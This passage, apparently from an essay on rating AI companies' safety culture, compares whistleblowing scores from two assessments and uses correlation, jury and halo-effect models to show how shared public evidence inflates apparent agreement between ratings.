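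Google's score is surprising because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google has a public code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but it earned most of its points by describing its internal policy in the institute's survey. For example, Google gets 10 for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media when other channels have failed, while Anthropic gets 0. Outsiders can check Anthropic's score against its public policy, but they have to trust Google's description of its internal one.

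Alibaba Cloud has a public code of ethics with similar provisions, but it didn't answer the survey. Part of the gap between Google's 5.6 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.5 is therefore due to Google having answered it. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it hasn't published the details. A score at or near 0 can mean that a company has no policy, that it keeps its policy private, or that it left some questions blank.

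Scoring missing information as 0 makes sense as an incentive to publish. The institute points out that private policies can hide restrictive terms, and a company that could escape a low score by staying silent would have a reason to do so. The rule has a drawback for measurement, though. Stelling and colleagues also use it, so the two assessments can agree about a company that publishes little without either group knowing anything about its staff.

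One row of the Future of Life Institute's table that is particularly relevant to culture rates whether companies measure how well their reporting system works, for instance by tracking retaliation incidents and asking people who raised concerns whether they were satisfied. All nine companies get 0. Companies can produce such figures. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as highly open about their internal whistleblowing systems, and says that such companies even publish annual statistics.

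### Scoring culture from promises

Stelling and colleagues score companies on three culture items. The first is "tone from the top", meaning leaders' stated commitment to managing risk. The second is risk culture, which covers things like training and safety drills, and the third is whether staff can speak up. The items have equal weight and together make up 10% of the risk governance score, or 2.5% of a company's overall score.

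NVIDIA, whose framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs, got the highest score for risk culture, 75%. Anthropic got 50%, mainly for mandatory training in information security. For speaking up, Anthropic and G42 got 90% and Microsoft 75%. OpenAI got only 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't include a promise not to retaliate. That promise is in a separate policy, which Stelling and colleagues didn't score. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI 10 out of 10 for the policy's provisions against retaliation.

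xAI does surprisingly well. It got 50% for tone from the top, 50% for risk culture and 75% for speaking up, which averages 58%, well above Microsoft's 32%. The score for tone rests on statements in xAI's framework that it takes safety seriously and that advanced AI could help people build weapons. The score for speaking up rests on two promises. Employees may anonymously report breaches of the framework, with protection from retaliation, and they may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

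The score for risk culture has the weakest basis. Stelling and colleagues awarded it because xAI's framework mentions surveying employees. But the survey would ask for their predictions about AI, such as future benchmark results, so it wouldn't show whether anyone was afraid to object to a launch. xAI also includes the survey in a list of information it "may publish".

Over the same period, xAI's governance grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C− to D to F. The D comes from the Winter 2025 edition, for which the institute collected evidence until November 2025, three months after xAI published the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. The two assessments are closer than these figures suggest, because the institute's grade covers much more than culture. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16% on risk governance as a whole, below the median of 20%, though xAI's promises make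 it look like one of the better companies on culture specifically.

The raters also seem to have treated the same xAI promise differently. One of the 29 items in the Future of Life Institute's policy analysis is explicit protection for staff who report breaches of a safety framework. xAI gets 0 for this, although its framework promises such protection. The institute names xAI's answers to an earlier survey as the source for its scores, so the institute's staff may have missed the promise or thought it too thin to count. Either way, the raters more likely differed because they used different documents than because they disagreed about xAI's culture. Neither group had evidence of how xAI had treated an employee who raised a safety concern.

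### OpenAI's resignations and exit agreements

The events at OpenAI in 2024 show how a rating can include one company's troubles several times. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition has nine items on OpenAI's reporting culture. Eight are from 2024, and the other is the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

In February, the researcher William Saunders resigned and later said that OpenAI's leaders weren't adequately addressing catastrophic risks. In April, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, left in May, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, also announced her departure, raising similar concerns.

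Also in May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel former employees' vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they disparaged OpenAI. Altman apologised, and OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never used them. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and people from other companies signed an open letter demanding a right to warn about AI risks. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally prevented staff from alerting regulators. In October, Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI dissolved the team he had led on readiness for artificial general intelligence.

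Some of these eight items overlap. The Vox report and the complaint to regulators are both about OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff, which the signatories of the open letter also criticised. Saunders, who has his own item, also signed the letter. For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute replaced the list with a one-sentence recap that again mentions the agreements, and it repeated the recap in Summer 2026. The agreements therefore appear five times in one indicator over three editions, three times in the original list and once in each recap.

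They also affected the other indicators on whistleblowing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after media reports about its restrictive terms. In the same edition, the institute praised OpenAI as the only company to have published one. The same scandal therefore counted against OpenAI's reporting culture and, indirectly, in favour of its transparency.

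The recap in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition omits details about the earlier events. It mentions "safety-driven resignations" without names, and the only date it gives for the 2024 events is June 2024, for the open letter. Under the institute's own rule, evidence more than 24 months old should count half as much as recent evidence. Five of the eight items were that old by the time reviewers graded the edition, but a reviewer who had only the recap couldn't have applied the rule.

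OpenAI's governance grade rose from C− to C+ in the edition that replaced the list with the recap. The shorter text may have helped, but so may two other changes. OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered better than an ordinary for-profit company, and two of the eight reviewers were new.

Stelling and colleagues read only frameworks, so none of these events entered their scores. But their assessment and the institute's index both credit Anthropic for the same decision on non-disparagement agreements, citing different documents. In mid-2024, soon after the Vox report, Anthropic announced that it had begun removing non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. The institute lists this announcement as evidence of Anthropic's reporting culture.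 Anthropic's 2025 framework contains a similar commitment, which Stelling and colleagues count towards Anthropic's 90% score for speaking up.

### Whether departures belong in both measures

Someone building a culture measure might reply that it should include departures even if other raters use them too. If safety researchers leave because managers ignore them, that is part of the company's culture, and leaving departures out only because the institute also uses them would make the measure worse. In Brogden and Taylor's terms, omitting departures would avoid some contamination but make the measure deficient.

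This reply is right about how to build the measure. The evidence on OpenAI's exit agreements is about as good as outsiders can hope for, since it includes documents, an apology and a change of policy. A measure that gave OpenAI full marks for early 2024 would be faulty. But the reply doesn't justify using the institute's grades to validate the measure. Readers who already accept the documents learn nothing more about OpenAI when two groups of raters mark it down for them.

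The overlap in evidence weakens some claims more than others. One measure is enough to establish that OpenAI had a serious problem with its exit agreements. Showing that its culture was worse than xAI's requires evidence about both companies, but the Future of Life Institute had nine items on OpenAI and none on xAI. Any measure that counts public departures and disputes would have favoured xAI. Several such measures could all have been correct, but they would have agreed even if xAI's staff had been just as unhappy and had kept quiet.

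Leike, Krueger, Kokotajlo and Saunders expressed similar concerns when explaining why they left OpenAI, which is stronger evidence than one person's account. But they were colleagues who may have influenced one another, and people who were content had little reason to speak publicly. In his farewell message, Brundage reported that some colleagues thought speaking up had serious downsides, but added that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. A rater could count this for or against OpenAI, and one who already thought badly of the company would probably count it against.

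One compromise is to keep departures in the culture measure and compare it only with ratings that don't use them. The framework scores from Stelling and colleagues qualify, but they mostly reflect promises. A researcher could also use the Future of Life Institute's grades without the governance domain, but this would also discard company structure and whistleblowing policies, and departures might still affect the remaining grades. In Summer 2025, the institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost, and anyone grading OpenAI's safety research that year would have had reason to consider the same resignations.

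## What agreement can prove when two measures share inputs

Researchers can rarely remove every shared event from two measures, so they need to know how much they can infer from the measures' agreement when some events are still shared. A simple model can answer this for the extreme case, in which both measures depend entirely on the public record. Their agreement then depends on how closely each follows the record, and is unaffected by how closely the record follows safety culture.

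### A model with one public record

The model assigns each company four values. C is the company's actual safety culture, which nobody can observe directly. P is the public record, reduced to a single number for how good the company looks in it. R is a safety rating, and M is a culture measure. All four have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between any two is the average of their product.

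Culture influences the record, and the record influences both scores:

- P = vC + error
- R = aP + error
- M = bP + error

Here v, a and b are correlations between 0 and 1. The error in P is whatever makes the record misleading, such as a newspaper getting the reason for a resignation wrong. The error in R might come from a reviewer misreading a document, and the error in M from an arbitrary choice of weights. The three errors are unrelated to each other and to culture.

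To find the correlation between R and M, multiply them together and take the average. This gives four terms. Three of them contain an error and average to zero, and the fourth is ab times the average of P², which is 1. The same method gives the validity of each score, meaning its correlation with C:

- corr(R, M) = ab
- corr(R, C) = av
- corr(M, C) = bv

The first formula doesn't contain v, so the agreement is the same whether the record is excellent or worthless. The table shows what happens as the record gets worse when a and b are both 0.9, meaning that the rating and the measure both follow the record closely.

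| Correlation between record and culture (v) | Agreement between rating and measure | Validity of each | Agreement due to culture | Agreement due to the record's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The last two columns divide the agreement into abv², which comes from culture, and ab(1 − v²), which comes from errors in the record that affect both scores. A researcher sees only the 0.81 and can't tell which row applies.

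The same agreement of 0.81 would be strong evidence of validity if R and M each followed culture directly, with separate errors. Their agreement would then be the product of their validities. Since no correlation can exceed 1, each would need a validity of at least 0.81, and if they were equally valid, both would have a validity of 0.9, the square root of 0.81. With a shared record, and a equal to b, each score's validity is v times the square root of the agreement, or 0.9v. Nobody knows v, so the agreement alone cannot show how valid the scores are.

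The model also shows why it is risky to improve a culture measure by tuning it against a rating, since agreement can rise much more than validity. Suppose a researcher adjusts the weights until b rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Agreement with the rating rises from 0.54 to 0.81, but if v is 0.3, validity rises only from 0.18 to 0.27.

### Adding a source inside the company

Suppose we also have a source S that doesn't depend on the record, such as a confidential staff survey. If S has a correlation of 0.8 with culture and its own separate errors, its correlation with the culture measure is 0.8 × v × b, which is 0.65 if v is 0.9, 0.22 if v is 0.3, and 0 if v is 0. The survey can therefore distinguish these cases despite its errors. It meets the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's criterion for useful new evidence because it could rule out a rival explanation of the agreement.

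If v is 0.3, this survey has a validity of 0.8 and the culture measure has a validity of 0.27. But the survey's correlation with the rating is 0.22, while the culture measure's is 0.81, so a researcher who trusted the rating as a criterion might discard the survey.

The survey's errors must be separate. Suppose staff don't know much about how other teams handle safety concerns, so they answer from what they have read in the press. The survey then follows the record instead of culture. If its correlation with the record is 0.8, its correlation with the culture measure is 0.72 whatever the value of v. An independent survey would give a lower correlation, 0.65, when the record was good, so a high correlation with an inside source doesn't prove that the source is independent. Checking for independence takes other methods, such as partial correlation, which measures how far two scores still agree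 when the record is held constant.

Nine companies are also too few to reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.65 from one of 0.22. A researcher who picked whichever value was closer to the observed correlation would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Reducing that error rate to one in twenty would take roughly 40 companies.

Real ratings don't depend entirely on the public record. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers may hear things from friends inside the companies, which would give R a direct connection to C. Suppose, generously, that the rating is an equal mixture of the record and the survey described above. Its agreement with the culture measure is then 0.83 if v is 0.9 and 0.71 if v is 0.3. Both would look like good agreement, and nine companies are far too few to distinguish them. The mixed rating would be a much better guide to culture than the record alone, but its agreement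 with M would hardly show whether M was any good.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The same difficulty arises within a single rating when several reviewers read the same material, as the Future of Life Institute's seven do. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally reliable and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the equivalent number of independent sources, in the form that Broomell and Budescu (2009) give in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, is

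n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

We can derive the formula by splitting each reviewer's error into a part that all the reviewers share, such as a mistake in the grading sheets, and a personal part. If one reviewer's error has a variance of 1, the shared part has a variance of r and the personal part has a variance of 1 − r. Averaging n reviewers divides the personal variance by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the average has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The average of k independent reviewers has an error variance of 1/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the formula.

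If r is 0.6, seven reviewers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more reviewers reduces only the personal part, so even a panel of thousands would be worth less than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. The table gives results for other values of r.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Two reviewers are worth | Seven reviewers are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
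| 0 | 2 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure for the institute's panel, because calculating it would require the reviewers' individual grades, which are confidential, and the companies' true scores, which don't exist.

We can't reliably estimate r from how closely experts agree, since they may agree because they are all right. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. All had the same five pieces of information, such as the number of pages advertisers had already committed to. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60, but the correlation between their errors could be higher or lower.

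Broomell and Budescu also explain why experts who think differently can still give similar answers. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues, which are pieces of information like the indicators on a grading sheet, and adds some random error. Two experts agree more if they use similar weights and add less random error. They also agree more if the cues are correlated, and this correlation can matter more than the weights.

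Suppose two reviewers rate the same companies using 36 indicators, and each averages a different 18. If any two indicators have a correlation of just 0.3 and the reviewers make no random errors, the correlation between their scores is 0.89. Their scores agree this closely, even though they share no indicators, because a company that does well on one indicator tends to do well on others.

Two reviewers who weight the same indicators differently can still give similar grades if the indicators are correlated. Their agreement is evidence about safety culture if the indicators are correlated because they all reflect culture. But the indicators may also be correlated because some companies employ more people to write policies, in which case both reviewers have mostly measured the size of the policy team. Letting reviewers choose their own weights, as the Future of Life Institute does, therefore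 doesn't make their grades independent.

### Counting one report several times

Shared inputs cause another mistake when a reader combines several scores. To combine evidence correctly using Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to punish or not punish staff who raise safety concerns. A newspaper then reports that a researcher has resigned in protest, and such a report is three times as likely if the company punishes those staff as if it doesn't. The odds that it punishes them rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

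The reader next sees that the company has a poor safety rating and a poor score on a culture measure. She doesn't know that both are based entirely on the same newspaper report. If she treats them as two new pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, she multiplies by 3 three times and gets odds of 27:1, or 96%, though she still has only one report. The correct likelihood ratio for the rating is 1, because a rater who had read the report would have given a poor grade whether or not the report was true. The same applies to the culture measure, so she should stay at 75%.

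More often the overlap is partial. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) treats the case of a decision maker who consults experts who share some of their information. Suppose the rating also reflects a lawsuit the reader hasn't heard about, with a likelihood ratio of 2. She should multiply her existing odds of 3:1 by 2 to get 6:1, or 86%. If she instead multiplies them by 6, the ratio for the rating as a whole, she counts the shared evidence twice and gets 18:1, or 95%.

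To avoid counting the same event more than once, a reader needs to know which events the raters used and how much weight they gave them, which is easier to learn from SaferAI's published reasoning than from the Future of Life Institute's grades. This applies to favorable evidence too. A reader who is impressed by a company's whistleblowing policy, and then by two high scores that give credit for the policy, has counted it three times.

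### Jurors who share the same evidence

Juries are the clearest example of how shared evidence affects a group's verdict. The classical result, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that each juror is more likely than not to vote correctly and that the jurors' votes are independent given whether the defendant is guilty. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of seven is right 87% of the time, and a jury of thousands is almost never wrong.

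Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that most real juries and many panels don't meet the second condition, which weakens this argument for large expert panels. They give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the hair, as would any additional jurors. Someone who knew the truth and saw the first ten jurors get it wrong would guess that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to get it wrong too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten wouldn't help predict the eleventh.

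In Dietrich and List's model, therefore, guilt or innocence affects the body of evidence, and the evidence affects each vote. They assume that the votes are independent given the evidence, and that each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer makes the best possible use of the evidence but doesn't know the truth, so misleading evidence misleads the ideal observer too.

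They prove that the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer as the jury grows, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors can correct for poor interpretation of the evidence, but not for misleading evidence.

Suppose each juror has a 70% chance of interpreting the evidence ideally, and there is an 80% chance that the evidence points to the truth. A single juror is right 62% of the time, by interpreting good evidence well (0.8 × 0.7) or misleading evidence badly (0.2 × 0.3). A jury of seven is right 72% of the time, and no jury, however large, can do better than 80%.

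The difference is greatest when the jury is unanimous. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. If seven independent jurors, each right 70% of the time, all voted for guilt, guilt would be 99.7% probable. With the shared evidence above, seven unanimous votes make it 79.8% probable, and even ten million would leave it at 80%, so a court that required 95% could never convict. In a very large jury with shared evidence, a unanimous vote for guilt supports guilt no more than a 70% majority does, because either is enough to establish what the ideal observer would conclude.

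The first model in this section has a similar limit. If a researcher averages the scores of many raters who read the same record, the average approaches P, which has a validity of v. With v at 0.3 and a at 0.9, one rater's score has a validity of 0.27, the average of two has 0.28, and adding more raters cannot raise the validity above 0.30.

Dietrich and List contrast shared evidence with two other ways jurors' votes can depend on each other. Jurors may follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought. In earlier models of these cases, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided the votes aren't too highly correlated, because each vote has its own connection to the truth. It may take many more jurors, however. A rating that borrows a little from another but also has its own inside sources could therefore be more useful than one produced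 independently using only the public record.

The jury model is only an approximation for safety ratings. Reviewers give grades instead of voting guilty or not guilty, and they can use what they know from outside the grading sheets. If some of them have good private information, the limit applies only to the part of the panel's agreement that comes from the sheets.

### An accurate record and a badly read one

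These models don't make a low v more likely than a high one. If v is 0.9, the scores in the first table have a validity of 0.81 and there is little wrong with using them, but believing them would still require separate evidence that the record is accurate.

A single v also probably doesn't apply to everything. The record is an almost perfect guide to whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but probably a much poorer guide to what happens to people who use the policy.

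Agreement between two groups has some value even when they share all their evidence, because people often misread evidence, and agreement makes it less likely that such mistakes explain the scores. In the jury example, guilt is 62% probable after a single vote for guilt and 79.8% probable after seven unanimous votes. The increase comes entirely from better interpretation of the same evidence.

In the first model, the product of the two validities can't be greater than the agreement. If the agreement is only 0.25, at least one score has a validity of 0.5 or less, however good the record is. Agreement is therefore a reasonable first test for measures meant to summarise the record, since a measure full of arithmetic errors would fail it.

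### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

All of this assumes that independent evidence is better. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. As Landes (2021) states it, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than less varied evidence, other things equal. The thesis has exceptions, even though it seems obvious.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. They assume that a reliable instrument is always right and that an unreliable one gives positive reports at random with some fixed probability. They find that two reports from the same instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than reports from two instruments. An instrument that answers at random would probably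 contradict itself sooner or later, so getting the same answer twice is a reason to think the instrument is reliable.

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 50%, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. In general, a second positive report from the same instrument raises the probability more when the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is more than one half. In this example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

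If this applied to safety ratings, a second score from the same public record could be stronger evidence than one from a staff survey. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives a good reason to think it doesn't apply. He argues that unreliable sources in science are usually biased in a consistent direction rather than random. An economist who calculates a correlation from unsuitable data and then repeats the calculation will get the same misleading answer, so the repeat shouldn't increase her confidence.

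Claveau therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source is always biased the same way. In the example above, a second positive report from the same source leaves the probability at 69%, while a report from an independent source still raises it to 84%. In his model, full independence is always better than full dependence, as long as the sources have some chance of being reliable.

His version fits the public record better. If a newspaper misreports why someone resigned, both raters read the same wrong reason, so their agreement can't expose the mistake.

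Claveau gives an example of partial independence. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have settled little, because any hidden fault would have produced the same result again. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. This was a good check on OPERA's detector, where the fault turned out to be, but would have been a poor check on the beam. The value of a check depends on whether the two sources could be wrong for the same reason. A staff survey and a newspaper that both concern the same resignation can therefore still check each other if staff know about it first-hand.

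Even in Claveau's model, more independence can weaken confirmation when the sources are partially independent and each has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In some of these cases, a second positive report even lowers the probability of the hypothesis, because it suggests that both sources are biased towards positive reports. Philosophers still disagree about how to measure partial independence and how common these exceptions are. But someone who thought the public record had less than an 18% chance of being reliable would have no reason to use a rating built from it as a criterion.

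Osimani and Landes (2022), in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider biased sources whose reports still depend on the facts, such as medical studies paid for by a drug's manufacturer. In their model, repeating a study with the same set-up can be better than using a different one, depending on how strong a positive report from a biased study is as evidence compared with one from an unbiased study. A biased source can be very informative if it almost never misses a real effect and rarely reports a false one.

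The press might be like this for the companies it covers most closely. If journalists find nearly every serious dispute at OpenAI and seldom exaggerate one, a second article about a different dispute is valuable even if it comes from the same newspaper. The second article contains a new observation, like a second medical study. But a second rating that reuses the first article contains none, so it is more like running the economist's calculation twice.

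## Experiments and field studies of ratings shaped by reputation and known results

It is hard to show that reputation affects a real company's rating, because nobody knows what score the company would have received from raters who had never heard of it. Psychologists can avoid this problem in the laboratory by controlling what raters know. They can tell a group that it did well when it didn't, or show people each other's answers to a question with a known answer. Field studies of company and college ratings give less certain evidence about causes, but they involve real raters and real stakes.

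### Groups told that they had done well

In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people judge how a group works by what they know of its results. Groups of students spent about 30 minutes on a financial exercise. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done poorly, although all had done about equally well. As Rosenzweig (2007) recounts in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, members of the groups told they had done well remembered their groups as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change.

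These students had first-hand evidence of how their groups communicated, but a made-up result still changed what they reported. A researcher who surveyed them without knowing about the false results would have found that cohesive groups perform better. Staw's main concern was that many published findings about successful organisations might have arisen in this way.

The experiment was limited because the students had known their groups for only half an hour and had little other information about them. Downey, Chacko and McElroy (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, therefore repeated it with new groups and with groups that had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups' results almost exactly matched Staw's. The researchers expected shared history to make the established groups rely much less on the false reports, but it made a smaller difference. McElroy (1979), in *The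 Attribution Process and Organization Research*, adds that shared history directly affected only what students said about their own motivation.

McElroy also pointed out that Staw had measured some group qualities with a single question. He designed a new experiment with better scales, in which 164 students worked in simulated companies that produced spacecraft. He told some of the groups that they had done well. Those groups averaged 3.6 acceptable craft and the others 3.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the praised groups lost slightly more money. Even so, their members rated their groups' ability at 8.4 on an eleven-point scale, while members of the other groups gave 6.5. This mostly confirms that the students believed him, because the question asked how their group compared with others, which is close to what he had just told them.

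In *Individual Attribution of Group Performance among University Students in Metro Manila*, Santamaria also found that students given positive feedback rated their groups higher than those given negative feedback. The study used a convenience sample of only 63 participants.

The experiments are strong evidence that known results can change how people describe a group they belong to. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is among experts, who have more to go on than a student does after half an hour in a group and may be more careful with it. But unlike Staw's students, who saw their own groups at work, experts outside a company haven't seen its staff at work.

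### Seeing other people's answers

Raters can also influence one another directly. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied this with 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each good answer, so they had an incentive to be accurate but not to conform.

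Students answered two of the questions without seeing the others' answers. For another two, they saw the average of the group's previous answers before each new attempt, and for the last two they saw everyone's previous answers individually. The researchers changed which questions got each treatment from session to session, so that a difference between treatments couldn't be due to some questions being harder.

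Students who saw other people's answers moved their own answers closer to them. The spread of answers narrowed sharply, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. These students still became more confident than those who had not seen anyone else's answers.

A rule that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain what happened. It relates three quantities:

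group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

Suppose a company deserves a safety score of 8 out of 10, and two reviewers give it 2 and 10. Their average is 6, so the group's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20, and the variance of the scores is 16. The reviewers then see each other's scores and move to 5 and 7. The average score and the group's squared error don't change, but the average individual squared error falls to 5 and the variance to 1.

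Each reviewer has therefore become more accurate, although the panel has not. The closer agreement is also misleading because the true score of 8, which used to lie between the two reviewers' scores, is now above both. Someone who assumed that the truth lay within the panel's range would be wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues found something similar in Zurich. They ranked each group's twelve answers and scored how central the truth was among them, from 6 if it lay between the two middle answers to 0 if it lay outside the range. Groups that saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. The drop was larger when students saw only the average than when they saw all the individual answers.

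The Zurich students who saw averages were in a similar position to the Future of Life Institute's returning reviewers, who can see the panel's average grades from the previous edition. But months pass between editions, the companies change, and the reviewers get new evidence, whereas the students had nothing new to consider except each other's answers.

Social influence sometimes helps. In Lorenz and colleagues' data, the group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. The researchers attribute this to the particular questions, on which most students guessed too low but a few very high guesses pulled the displayed average above the true value. Moving towards the average therefore took most students in the right direction.

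Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, suggest a more general explanation. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups were more likely to improve after communicating when a few extreme answers skewed the initial distribution. Those answers distort a simple average, and discussion that gives some members more influence can reduce the distortion. Without that skew, groups did better if everyone kept an equal say. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) likewise concludes from a mathematical model that the effect depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

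Influence probably helps less with safety ratings than in some other cases, because grades run only from F to A+, which limits how much an extreme grade can distort an average. A student guessing the number of murders in Switzerland has no such limit and can answer 10,000. However, Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical questions with a factual answer, and reviewers who talk to each other can also exchange evidence, which may be more useful than exchanging grades.

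### Admired companies and past profits

Business researchers have long worried that something like Staw's result affects ratings of real companies. Every year *Fortune* magazine asks executives, directors and financial analysts to score large companies on eight attributes, including the quality of their management and products, and publishes a list of the most admired. Researchers have often used these scores to measure reputation.

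Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies*, found that past financial results explained 55% of the variance in companies' overall ratings in Fortune's 1991 survey, a correlation of 0.74. Two surveys that each had this correlation with past results, and otherwise had nothing in common, would have a correlation of 0.55 with each other. Someone who didn't know about the influence of past results might take this as good evidence that both surveys measured the quality of management.

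Fryxell and Wang (1994), in *The Fortune Corporate "Reputation" Index*, examined how scores on the eight attributes relate to one another. They concluded that raters' views of a company's financial prospects affected nearly all the scores, except possibly the one for community and environmental responsibility. The eight scores therefore contain much less than eight separate pieces of information.

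Well-managed companies tend to make more money, so even a perfectly accurate rater would give profitable companies higher scores for management. Some of the attributes, such as financial soundness, are directly about money. The 55% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the halo from these financial results than as an estimate of it.

The link also varies. In a sample of 149 companies, two financial measures from the 1980s explained only 12% to 14% of the variance in ratings published in 1993, though the long gap may have weakened the relationship. In *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011) found a far weaker link in more recent surveys than Brown and Perry had found in 1991. They also found it important to account for a company's industry, and concluded that the ratings remain a useful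 source of data on reputation.

Raters may have become less influenced by profits, or they may have started paying attention to different figures. Bermiss, Zajac and King, in *Under Construction*, studied the *Fortune* rankings over several decades and found that raters relied heavily on traditional financial measures and also on newer ones as these came into fashion. An analysis that used only the traditional measures could therefore find a weaker link between profits and ratings even if financial success still impressed raters. Researchers looking for a halo effect can detect only the influences they have thought to measure.

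Brown and Perry proposed removing the halo statistically, by using only the part of each company's rating that its financial results don't predict. If profitable companies really are better managed, this removes relevant evidence along with the bias. Similarly, if companies with a good reputation for safety generally deserve it, removing everything related to reputation from safety ratings could make them less accurate.

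### Cultures described after the results were known

Rosenzweig argues that the same problem affects written accounts of companies. *Fortune*'s survey ranked Dell first in February 2005. Two years later, after its performance declined, commentators blamed complacency, reluctance to change and a cultural problem that began at the top. Rosenzweig replies that Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that its dominance wouldn't last and had already expanded into storage, printers and televisions. He suspects that if they had moved into software instead and failed, commentators would have accused them of arrogance.

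Researchers have built some influential measures of culture from such accounts. For *Built to Last* (1994), Jim Collins and Jerry Porras compared 18 highly successful companies with 18 less successful ones in the same industries. They read over 100 books and 3,000 documents, and concluded that features such as a strong culture and a core ideology distinguished the successful companies. Rosenzweig objects that the people who wrote many of those documents knew which companies were successful. Reading more documents with the same bias couldn't correct it.

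He adds that in the five years after the study ended, profitability improved at five of the successful companies and declined at eleven. He takes this as a sign that Collins and Porras had described success instead of finding its causes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledges, because companies chosen for exceptional results have usually had some good luck, and their results would tend to fall back even if the account of their culture was correct. His point about the documents doesn't depend on what happened to the companies later.

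An outsider measuring safety culture from press coverage is in a similar position to Collins and Porras. After an accident or a wave of resignations, journalists look for signs that the culture was bad, and former employees may remember earlier disagreements as warnings. At a company with no scandal, the same disagreements might pass for healthy debate. Rosenzweig thinks the halo effect is strong for qualities like leadership and culture because they are ambiguous, so people judge them by something more concrete. By this reasoning, the effect should be weaker when the question is whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

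### Rankings that influence the next ranking

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American colleges partly by asking senior college administrators to rate other institutions. For many years these peer assessments made up a quarter of a college's overall score. The administrators have usually seen the previous rankings, so a high rank could improve a college's reputation and help it rank highly again.

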